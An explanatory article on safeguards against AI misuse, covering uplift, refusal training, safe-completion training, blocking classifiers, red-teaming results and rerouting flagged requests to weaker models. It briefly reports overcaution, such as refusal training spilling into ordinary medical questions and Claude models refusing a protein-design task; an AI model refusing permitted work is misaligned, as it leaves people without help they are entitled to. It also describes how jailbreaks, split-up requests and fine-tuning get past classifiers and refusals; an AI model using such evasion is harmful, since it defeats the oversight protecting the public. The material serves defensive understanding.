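# Limiting a model's capability compared with refusing requests, as safeguards against AI misuse

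## Uplift, misuse and the kinds of safeguard

Safeguards against AI misuse are the measures a developer takes to keep people from deliberately using its model to do serious harm. Developers treat harm that a model does without a malicious user as a separate problem, misalignment, with its own safeguards. Most work on misuse safeguards concerns cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, where a capable model could supply skill that most would-be attackers lack. Developers have two broad options. They can leave the model's abilities as they are and have the model, or a system around it, decline certain requests. Or they can limit the capability available to users, by passing some requests to a weaker model or by training the model without the dangerous skill.

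Suppose someone pastes a few hundred lines of server code into a chat window and asks whether the code has a security flaw and how an attacker would exploit it. The provider can do four things with this request:

- It can let its best model answer in full.
- It can refuse, either because it has trained the model to decline such questions or because a classifier (a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and flags those in a restricted category) has stopped the exchange.
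- It can hand the question to a less capable model, which may explain the general type of flaw and miss the subtle one. This is fallback, and the model the person originally asked for is the primary model.
- It can offer only a model that never learned the skill, or has lost it through later training. This is capability removal. Such a model has nothing to decline, and its answer is simply poor.

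The engineer who maintains the server and the intruder who wants to break into it could send exactly the same words.

### Uplift

How much the choice matters depends on uplift, the help a model gives a person towards a harmful goal beyond what they could get from other available tools. Uplift is a difference. Write p(model) for the chance that a given person reaches the goal with the model, and p(baseline) for the chance with everything else at hand. Then:

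uplift = p(model) − p(baseline)

Researchers estimate uplift with controlled trials. These "uplift studies" typically randomise people to use either AI assistance or existing resources such as search engines, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The difference between the groups can also be measured in time, money or expertise saved.

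A model's uplift changes when the baseline, a person's chance of success without that model, changes. Suppose a person has a 10 per cent chance of success with a search engine and a 30 per cent chance with a new model, so the model's uplift is 20 percentage points. If another company releases an equally able model a year later that anyone can download, the baseline rises to 30 per cent and the first model's uplift falls to zero, even though its output is the same. The person still has a 30 per cent chance of success, but withholding the first model's answer no longer reduces it. In cybersecurity the baseline can change even without new models, because vendors patch old flaws and new ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum also expects some of today's advanced capabilities to become ordinary defensive practice.

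Developers measure uplift against different baselines. Amazon's threshold for cyber capability counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools, so it rises as those improve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding what protections a model needs, measures help with biological and chemical weapons against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model's rating does not fall when competitors catch up. OpenAI does use a moving baseline at a later stage, through a clause on "marginal risk". If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. A fixed baseline seems better for judging whether a model is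 dangerous at all, and a moving one for judging whether a particular safeguard still achieves anything.

By the same subtraction, handing the server question to a weaker model removes p(primary) − p(fallback) and leaves p(fallback) − p(baseline). If the fallback model is no better than what anyone can download, the remainder is about zero, and refusing outright would add no further protection. If the fallback model is well above the baseline, it still gives an attacker real help. Much of the disagreement over the two designs is about the size of that remainder, which only measurement can settle.

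Measuring uplift still requires some judgement. Several companies define their thresholds in terms of "significant" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these terms have no agreed meaning. It also leaves open how to compare a small uplift to many novices with a large uplift to a single attacker. Most frameworks focus on people with little skill and barely cover well-resourced professional groups, which could do the most damage with a model's help even though they may need it least.

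### Dual use, errors and jailbreaks

The server question is an example of dual use, meaning knowledge or tasks that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. People have to find a flaw before they can either repair or exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives an example from biology, where training data on pathogens lets a model assist with vaccine development but might also let it help someone modify a dangerous organism.

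Any system that sorts such requests makes two kinds of error. It flags some harmless requests (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. With dual-use questions, better engineering cannot eliminate some of these errors, because the engineer and the intruder differ in intent, which may not be evident from the text.

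Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful (the figures are again invented), a classifier that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in a hundred is harmful. Whatever the provider does with flagged requests therefore mostly affects people who meant no harm, which is the main reason it matters in practice whether the provider refuses those requests or answers them less well.

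Some users try to produce false negatives with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks. Jailbreaks are possible because refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the preparations for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large gain on OpenAI's own test set, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals. OpenAI relies on classifiers and later investigation to catch what the model lets through.

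Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot enforce most of these safeguards. Classifiers, fallback and identity checks normally run on the provider's servers, so they don't cover a copy running elsewhere. Companies that build products on the model can add their own filters, but a person who wants the model unfiltered will not. The only safeguards within a downloaded copy are those from training, which can teach the model to refuse or leave out harmful capabilities. The refusals are fragile. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. Open-weight models matter even to providers who never release one, because the uplift from any other model is measured against what is already available, and each capable release raises that baseline.

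### Five classes of safeguard

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum sorted its members' practices into five classes. The classification describes what these companies do or are researching, but does not independently test what works.

- Capability limitation: the developer changes the model's training or its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) so that the model lacks the harmful knowledge. Examples are filtering the training data, "unlearning" a particular skill afterwards, and distillation, here the making of a specialised version of a large model with abilities confined to certain fields.
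- Behavioural alignment: the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests, using examples of proper refusals and feedback from people or from other AI systems.
- Detection and intervention: classifiers, and sometimes human reviewers, look for signs of misuse in requests, answers or the model's internal activity. The provider then responds in proportion, from blocking an answer to ending a session or, in severe cases, informing the police.
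- Access control: the provider decides who may use a model, which of its capabilities they can reach and what outside systems it can touch. Identity checks, tiers of access and staged releases belong here.
- Supporting the wider ecosystem: the developer helps other people defend themselves, for instance by sharing information about threats or by supporting better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

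Developers normally combine several of these safeguards. A refusal of the server question might come from behavioural alignment or from detection and intervention, and the user may be unable to tell which.

The Frontier Model Forum restricts the first class, "capability limitation", to changes in a model's weights or training. A provider that uses fallback, sending flagged questions to a weaker model, changes neither. The primary model keeps its capability and will use it on the next question that passes the classifier. Fallback is therefore a hybrid, in which a classifier selects the questions to divert and a weaker model answers them. The Forum's list of common interventions includes blocking or modifying responses, ending sessions, human review and law enforcement, but not passing the request to another model. Fallback also resembles tiered access, but it restricts capability according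 to the request rather than the user.

Fallback relies on a classifier, so, as with any filter, a harmful request that the classifier misses gets the full answer. Capability removal avoids this gap because it uses no classifier, but the engineer who maintains the server then gets the poor answer every time. Other safeguards also span more than one of the Forum's categories. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, which combines refusal training with a judgement about the user. Under "safe-completion" training, which the Forum classes as behavioural alignment, a single model learns to give the educational part of a dual-use answer and withhold the operational part. As with fallback, the user gets less than the model could give, but no second model is involved.

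Developers have so far favoured refusal over limiting capability. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that they relied more on safeguards applied after release, because they could implement and assess those more reliably. It warned that filtering out all dual-use material would badly damage a model's value to scientists, doctors and security staff. It added that a model may rebuild a missing skill by combining harmless pieces of knowledge, and that a user can restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in the conversation or through further training. In February 2026 the Forum still called capability limitation largely experimental in the cyber field. OpenAI went further in 2025, writing that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Its framework gives three illustrative arguments that a release is safe from malicious users (the model refuses robustly, monitoring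 catches abusers in time, the people with access are trustworthy), and none relies on the model lacking the skill.

### The thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers reserve their heaviest protections for more capable models. Under the frameworks that the Forum's members have published, a company first assesses what a model can do. If the model crosses a set capability threshold, the company must put matching safeguards in place and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI runs the capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, to find out the most an attacker could extract.

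Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The notes list Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, as probably having crossed this threshold.

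CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised it in version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May 2026, to track the threat more closely, it said. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that follows changes to companies' terms, the older text covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer text, a model meets the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold.

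OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, across several fields. Both refer to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model is rated Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat of such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

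| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help, relative to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full production cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |

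The two biology levels are similar to CB-1 and CB-2. The lower level concerns known threats and novices, and the upper level concerns novel threats. The cyber levels depend much more on how far the model can get without a person directing it.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, using the definition from its 2025 framework. That definition may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework.

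## Refusal training and blocking classifiers

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, developers rely mostly on refusal training and blocking classifiers. Both leave the dangerous skill in place, so the protection depends on how hard they are to bypass.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. At that point it has broad abilities and no settled habit of declining anything. Developers add the habit afterwards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually combine several methods:

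- Examples: the developer collects requests together with the answers it wants, including refusals of dangerous requests, and trains the model to imitate them.
- Preferences: people compare different answers to the same question. The developer turns their choices into a reward and trains the model to give answers that score well.
- Written principles: an AI system grades answers against a set of written rules, which is easier to do at scale than asking people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment are examples.

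All of these methods work on the answers a model gives. A model that declines to help with a weapon is fully rewarded whether or not it could have written the instructions. Training therefore does little to remove the model's knowledge of the underlying chemistry, which it also needs for harmless questions. The model only has to learn to recognise a certain kind of request and respond differently. Developers can train against each new jailbreak, but too much of this training makes the model start declining ordinary medical questions.

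*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an academic test of twelve commercial models, fits this account. It separately measured how much hazardous chemistry and biology knowledge each model had, how well it resisted an automated attacker over several turns, and how usable its answers were once its resistance failed. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and the answers the most resistant models gave when they failed were no less usable. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but resistance rose in only some. An AI judge did the scoring, and its scores were about 18 to 24 points higher than those of human experts on a 100-point scale, so the results are more useful for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

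### Safe completions

A model with ordinary refusal training either answers or refuses, depending largely on how the request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one wording of the question and refused another that sounded more suspicious, although the information requested was the same.

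OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, trains the model on whether its answer is safe instead of on whether the request looks malicious. The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI attaches the relevant safety policy to a request and has a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the unsafe results. OpenAI then trains the new model on what remains, with the policy text removed from the request so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The trained model gives a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

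The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. Two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an invented example, a fully operational answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the general explanation. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as pointing to a safe alternative, so training rewards the model for doing more than apologising when it has to refuse.

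OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Refusal used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for a harmful act, but now depends on whether the answer would make that act materially easier. The model should still refuse a user who states a harmful intention, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the results. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less severe. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale,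 partly because a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one. The improvement on dual-use requests is better evidence for the method, although it comes from OpenAI's own grading.

Safe completion still leaves the decision with the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### How a blocking classifier works

A classifier gives the provider a check outside the model's own judgement, so an attacker has to get past both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out the method that Anthropic has since built on:

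1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side and purifying restricted chemicals on the other.
2. A model without refusal training writes many requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developer multiplies these by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds automatically generated attacks and a stock of ordinary harmless requests.
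3. The developer trains two language models on this material, one to judge requests and the other to judge answers.
4. Each classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks.
5. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes the threshold.

The last step requires a prediction, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful, given what the model has written so far. If pₜ is that estimate after t tokens and τ is the threshold, the system stops at the first t where

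pₜ > τ

False positives are a particular problem here because one brief spike in the score can end a harmless answer, and the system cannot resume it. Anthropic's later classifiers reduce this problem by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens.

The written rules make the system fairly easy to change. The developer can cover a new subject or type of attack by revising the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. Deciding what the rules should say is harder, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work.

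### The four cyber categories

Anthropic had to draw these lines for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners can use, but comes with more safeguards. After a suspension and relaunch, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers use:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
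|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit for a software flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging code | Allow, with any block counted as a probable error |

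Defenders sometimes carry out prohibited activities too, but Anthropic blocks these activities because attackers gain far more from them. Professional testers routinely do high-risk work, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier that sees only the conversation has little way of checking either.

The engineer's question about the server code can fall into more than one category. Asking for a working exploit is high-risk dual use. Asking whether the code has a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. Anthropic's classification therefore depends partly on what other models can do. When a competitor releases a model that finds subtler flaws, some requests should move from high-risk to low-risk, even though the requests themselves haven't changed.

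### Tests of the first system

Developers test classifiers by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an early version of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. When the required level of detail was close to the unguarded model's, the best attempt got six answers.

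That version was too strict for ordinary use, so Anthropic built a second, cheaper one and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the first version, so the two sets of results do not show that one system had both the robustness found in that testing and the lower costs of the second version.

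A public trial in February 2025 was less reassuring. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded system to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader gave participants instant feedback and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the trial.

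Simon Willison objected on his weblog to the choice of universal jailbreaks as the target. He would have counted a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions as a sign of worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a novice making a weapon needs detailed and reliable help at nearly every step, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. That argument is reasonable for weapons that take many steps to make, but weaker in cybersecurity, where one previously unknown flaw in widely used software could do great damage.

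Anthropic later moved some way towards Willison's view. In 2026 it published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough.

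### The 2026 successor

The first system checked the request and the answer with separate classifiers, so it could miss exchanges that looked harmful only as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50 per cent more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

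Their final design has two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It watches all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

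Since the probe only escalates requests and does not refuse them itself, many false positives are acceptable. The combination also works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

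| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two language-model stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

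Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. It uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. The 3.5 in the last column is a percentage of the compute used by the original pair of classifiers, not of the compute used to run the model.

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge because the counts are so small. The 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities at the original pair's rate and about two at the exchange classifier's rate. Finding only one is encouraging but could easily be luck. The bounty also reached only some kinds of attacker. Expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language-model stages, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

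Jailbreaking a model can also reduce its ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that had worked on the original system. The model scored 74.2 per cent without the attacks, and 32.3 and 49 per cent with them. A successful jailbreak of a strong model may therefore give no more help than a plain request to a weaker one. However, the difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

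### Red-teaming of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same arrangement of a probe and a larger classifier. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long, multi-step tasks in which the model uses software tools, since it considers these the most likely route to large-scale abuse. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused. The tests below check whether an attacker can stop the classifiers from flagging a request, so they are relevant whether flagged requests are refused or rerouted.

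Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 exploit-writing attempts in a test where nobody was trying to evade them. They flagged these attempts after an average of 27 turns, so a block can come well after the work has begun.

An outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful single-turn requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, with or without the help of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is a good result against attackers who copy methods from the internet, but weaker evidence of protection against those who invent new ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got the model to answer single-turn questions about finding and exploiting flaws.

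Longer tasks were harder to unlock. After about two more days, the Institute's testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish one. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The Institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time its staff needed does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

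At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. Most of that effort went into testing Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. In the public part of the bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, fairly simple task. In the private part, participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through direct programming access or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a serious attacker would want to do.

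Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task, and could rewind the conversation or break the task into smaller pieces. It succeeded on 73 per cent of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5, each with its normal safeguards. This is probably the best evidence that the new classifiers are an improvement, because Anthropic used the same attacker on all three models. But many of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic both built the attacker and trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated systems.

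Among the other outside testers, 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, again with safeguards like Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the strategy against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the released one. Anthropic had expected about this result, since it designed the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It planned to repair them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

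Together, the June 2026 results indicate that the classifiers stop people who rely on known tricks and delay experts by a few days. Whether that delay is enough depends on what the provider notices in that time.

### Retraining and divided requests

None of these results carries over to open-weight models, which run without the provider's classifiers and can lose their refusals after a little further training. The model already has the skills it holds back, so the training only has to change when it uses them. For customers who fine-tune a model on a company's own servers, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that the company could screen their training data and test the model before and after. Someone with a private copy can skip these checks, which is part of the appeal of models that never learned the dangerous material.

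The other weakness, which also affects hosted models, is that a classifier can only evaluate the text it is given. If someone splits a harmful project into harmless questions, each question can score below the threshold even though the answers add up to something the provider would have blocked. Running the classifier on the whole conversation reduces the problem. 10a Labs found that Fable 5's safeguards detected the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. But a person can also spread the pieces across separate conversations or accounts so that no single conversation contains the pattern.

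To detect attacks spread across many requests, providers examine stored records as well as live requests. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and gave the need to detect such attacks as one reason. It says that it will not use the data to train models, that it logs every time a person looks at the data, and that it will delete nearly all of it after 30 days. Offline monitoring, the analysis of past conversations, can then connect requests that looked unremarkable individually. It can also show what the classifiers have missed.

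Once the provider has found a pattern, it can act against the user as well as the request. Anthropic has described investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Such investigations also help against jailbreaks, because developing one takes many failed attempts and each failure leaves a record. An attacker who needs five days to break the classifiers has to avoid losing the account in that time.

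Monitoring takes effect after the model has given some of its answers, so it is more useful against a long project than against a single damaging reply. Human review is slow, and a banned user may come back under another name unless the provider checks identities. If a project lasts longer than 30 days, the records of its start may also be deleted before it ends.

The main burden falls on harmless users, because the provider has to keep everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous users. Some people with the best reasons to use a powerful model, such as those who handle classified or confidential material, are the least able to accept this. For them, the Forum suggests checking who they are at the start and monitoring them less afterwards.

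## Sending flagged requests to a less capable model

OpenAI introduced fallback for flagged cyber requests in February 2026, and Anthropic introduced its own version in June. After finding the flaw, the engineer from the server example might then ask for a working exploit to check that a patch closes it. Anthropic counts such a request as high-risk dual use, and OpenAI probably would too.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

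GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands over long tasks, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that covers the user's prompts, the model's answers and its use of tools. A fast classifier decides whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies it as low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or a harmful action, such as stealing data from someone else's system. OpenAI used the results to route some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

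OpenAI tested the second tier on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between low and high risk. It caught 77.8 per cent of the user prompts it should have flagged, and 88.8 per cent of the model's responses. Most of its flags were false positives, as only 37.1 per cent of the flagged prompts and 24.1 per cent of the flagged responses belonged in a restricted category. Error rates would differ on everyday traffic, but they were high for borderline requests like the engineer's.

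According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, at first only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice when a request was rerouted. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days, and its API logs showed which model had answered. Until the notices were added, some users could have received GPT-5.2's answer without realising it.

The checks mostly applied to whole accounts, so an engineer who often asked for exploits might have had to use GPT-5.2 for unrelated coding too. Users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity through OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

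How much capability the rerouting removed is unclear. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attack scenarios. OpenAI reports a score of 47 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, but that score counts four scenarios with no listed result as failures. Of the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten and GPT-5.2 completed seven.

Irregular, an outside security company, found no advantage for the newer model on three sets of offensive challenges:

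| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Evading defences | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, so small differences in their results are weak evidence of a difference in capability. But if GPT-5.2 was about as good at these tasks, rerouting them to it would not have protected anyone. A model that ranks lower overall may still be as good at the tasks a provider wants to restrict, so the provider has to compare its two models on those tasks.

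### From Fable 5 to Opus

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that routed flagged requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", which here means attempts to extract Fable 5's abilities to train a competing model.

In Anthropic's apps, the engineer would see the model change. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app re-runs the flagged request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice about the switch, and labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

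The conversation then stays on Opus. The engineer can select Fable 5 again at any time, but the exploit request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An engineer's innocent question about a log file could therefore be sent to the less capable model because the log contains an attacker's code.

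Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Users of Anthropic's apps can then edit the message and try again. People with a legitimate defensive purpose can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which eases the restrictions for approved users. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents by the company Accomplish AI, reports that Opus 4.8, which was already handling every request in place of Fable 5, also refused a protein-design task. Every Claude model in the test refused that task, so switching between them could not have completed it.

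At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output. By September 2026, it was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose these areas because its false-positive rates were lowest there. Such blocks remained free in cybersecurity, which implies that the cyber classifier still has a higher false-positive rate than the others.

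### What the API returns

Fallback is off by default in Claude's API, the programming interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a request is flagged and fallback is off, the API reports that the call worked but gives "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. It usually adds a category, such as cyber or biology. The developer then decides whether to show the user a refusal or try another model.

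Developers can automate the retry in two ways. They can name a fallback model in the request, and Anthropic's servers will pass the request to that model if it is blocked. Or their own software can detect the refusal and send the request again. At launch, developers had to use the second method on several cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, because the first was not available there. The user's software receives a refusal if every model on the developer's list refuses or if the fallback model is overloaded. If the model is overloaded, the API also recommends a model to try directly.

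Bricken and colleagues describe several mistakes developers can make with fallbacks. Each request needs its own fallback setting, so a "try again" button that builds requests separately can omit it and produce refusals that the rest of the program avoids. Resending a blocked request to Fable 5 usually triggers another block. When several agents work on one job, only the agent with the blocked request moves to the weaker model, so a developer who assumes they all switch will misread the results.

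A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. With Anthropic's automatic fallback, the user keeps what Fable 5 has already written, and Opus 4.8, the weaker model, continues from there. A marker in the data shows where the switch happened. If the classifier blocks Fable 5 before it writes anything, the text stream begins with Opus 4.8's answer. The usage record still shows which model wrote it, but the user of a product built on the API will learn this only if the developer displays it.

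### Which models reroute today

Anthropic has since extended fallback to other models and changed some of the pairs. Its help page for Fable 5 and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give the current arrangement:

| Primary model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Developing advanced language models | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
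| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 5 is listed in the table as both a primary model and a fallback. Anthropic considers it strong enough at cybersecurity to need a fallback of its own. In biology, Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk, so it answers with safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. A fallback model therefore only has to be weak in the restricted field, and can be one of the provider's best models for everything else.

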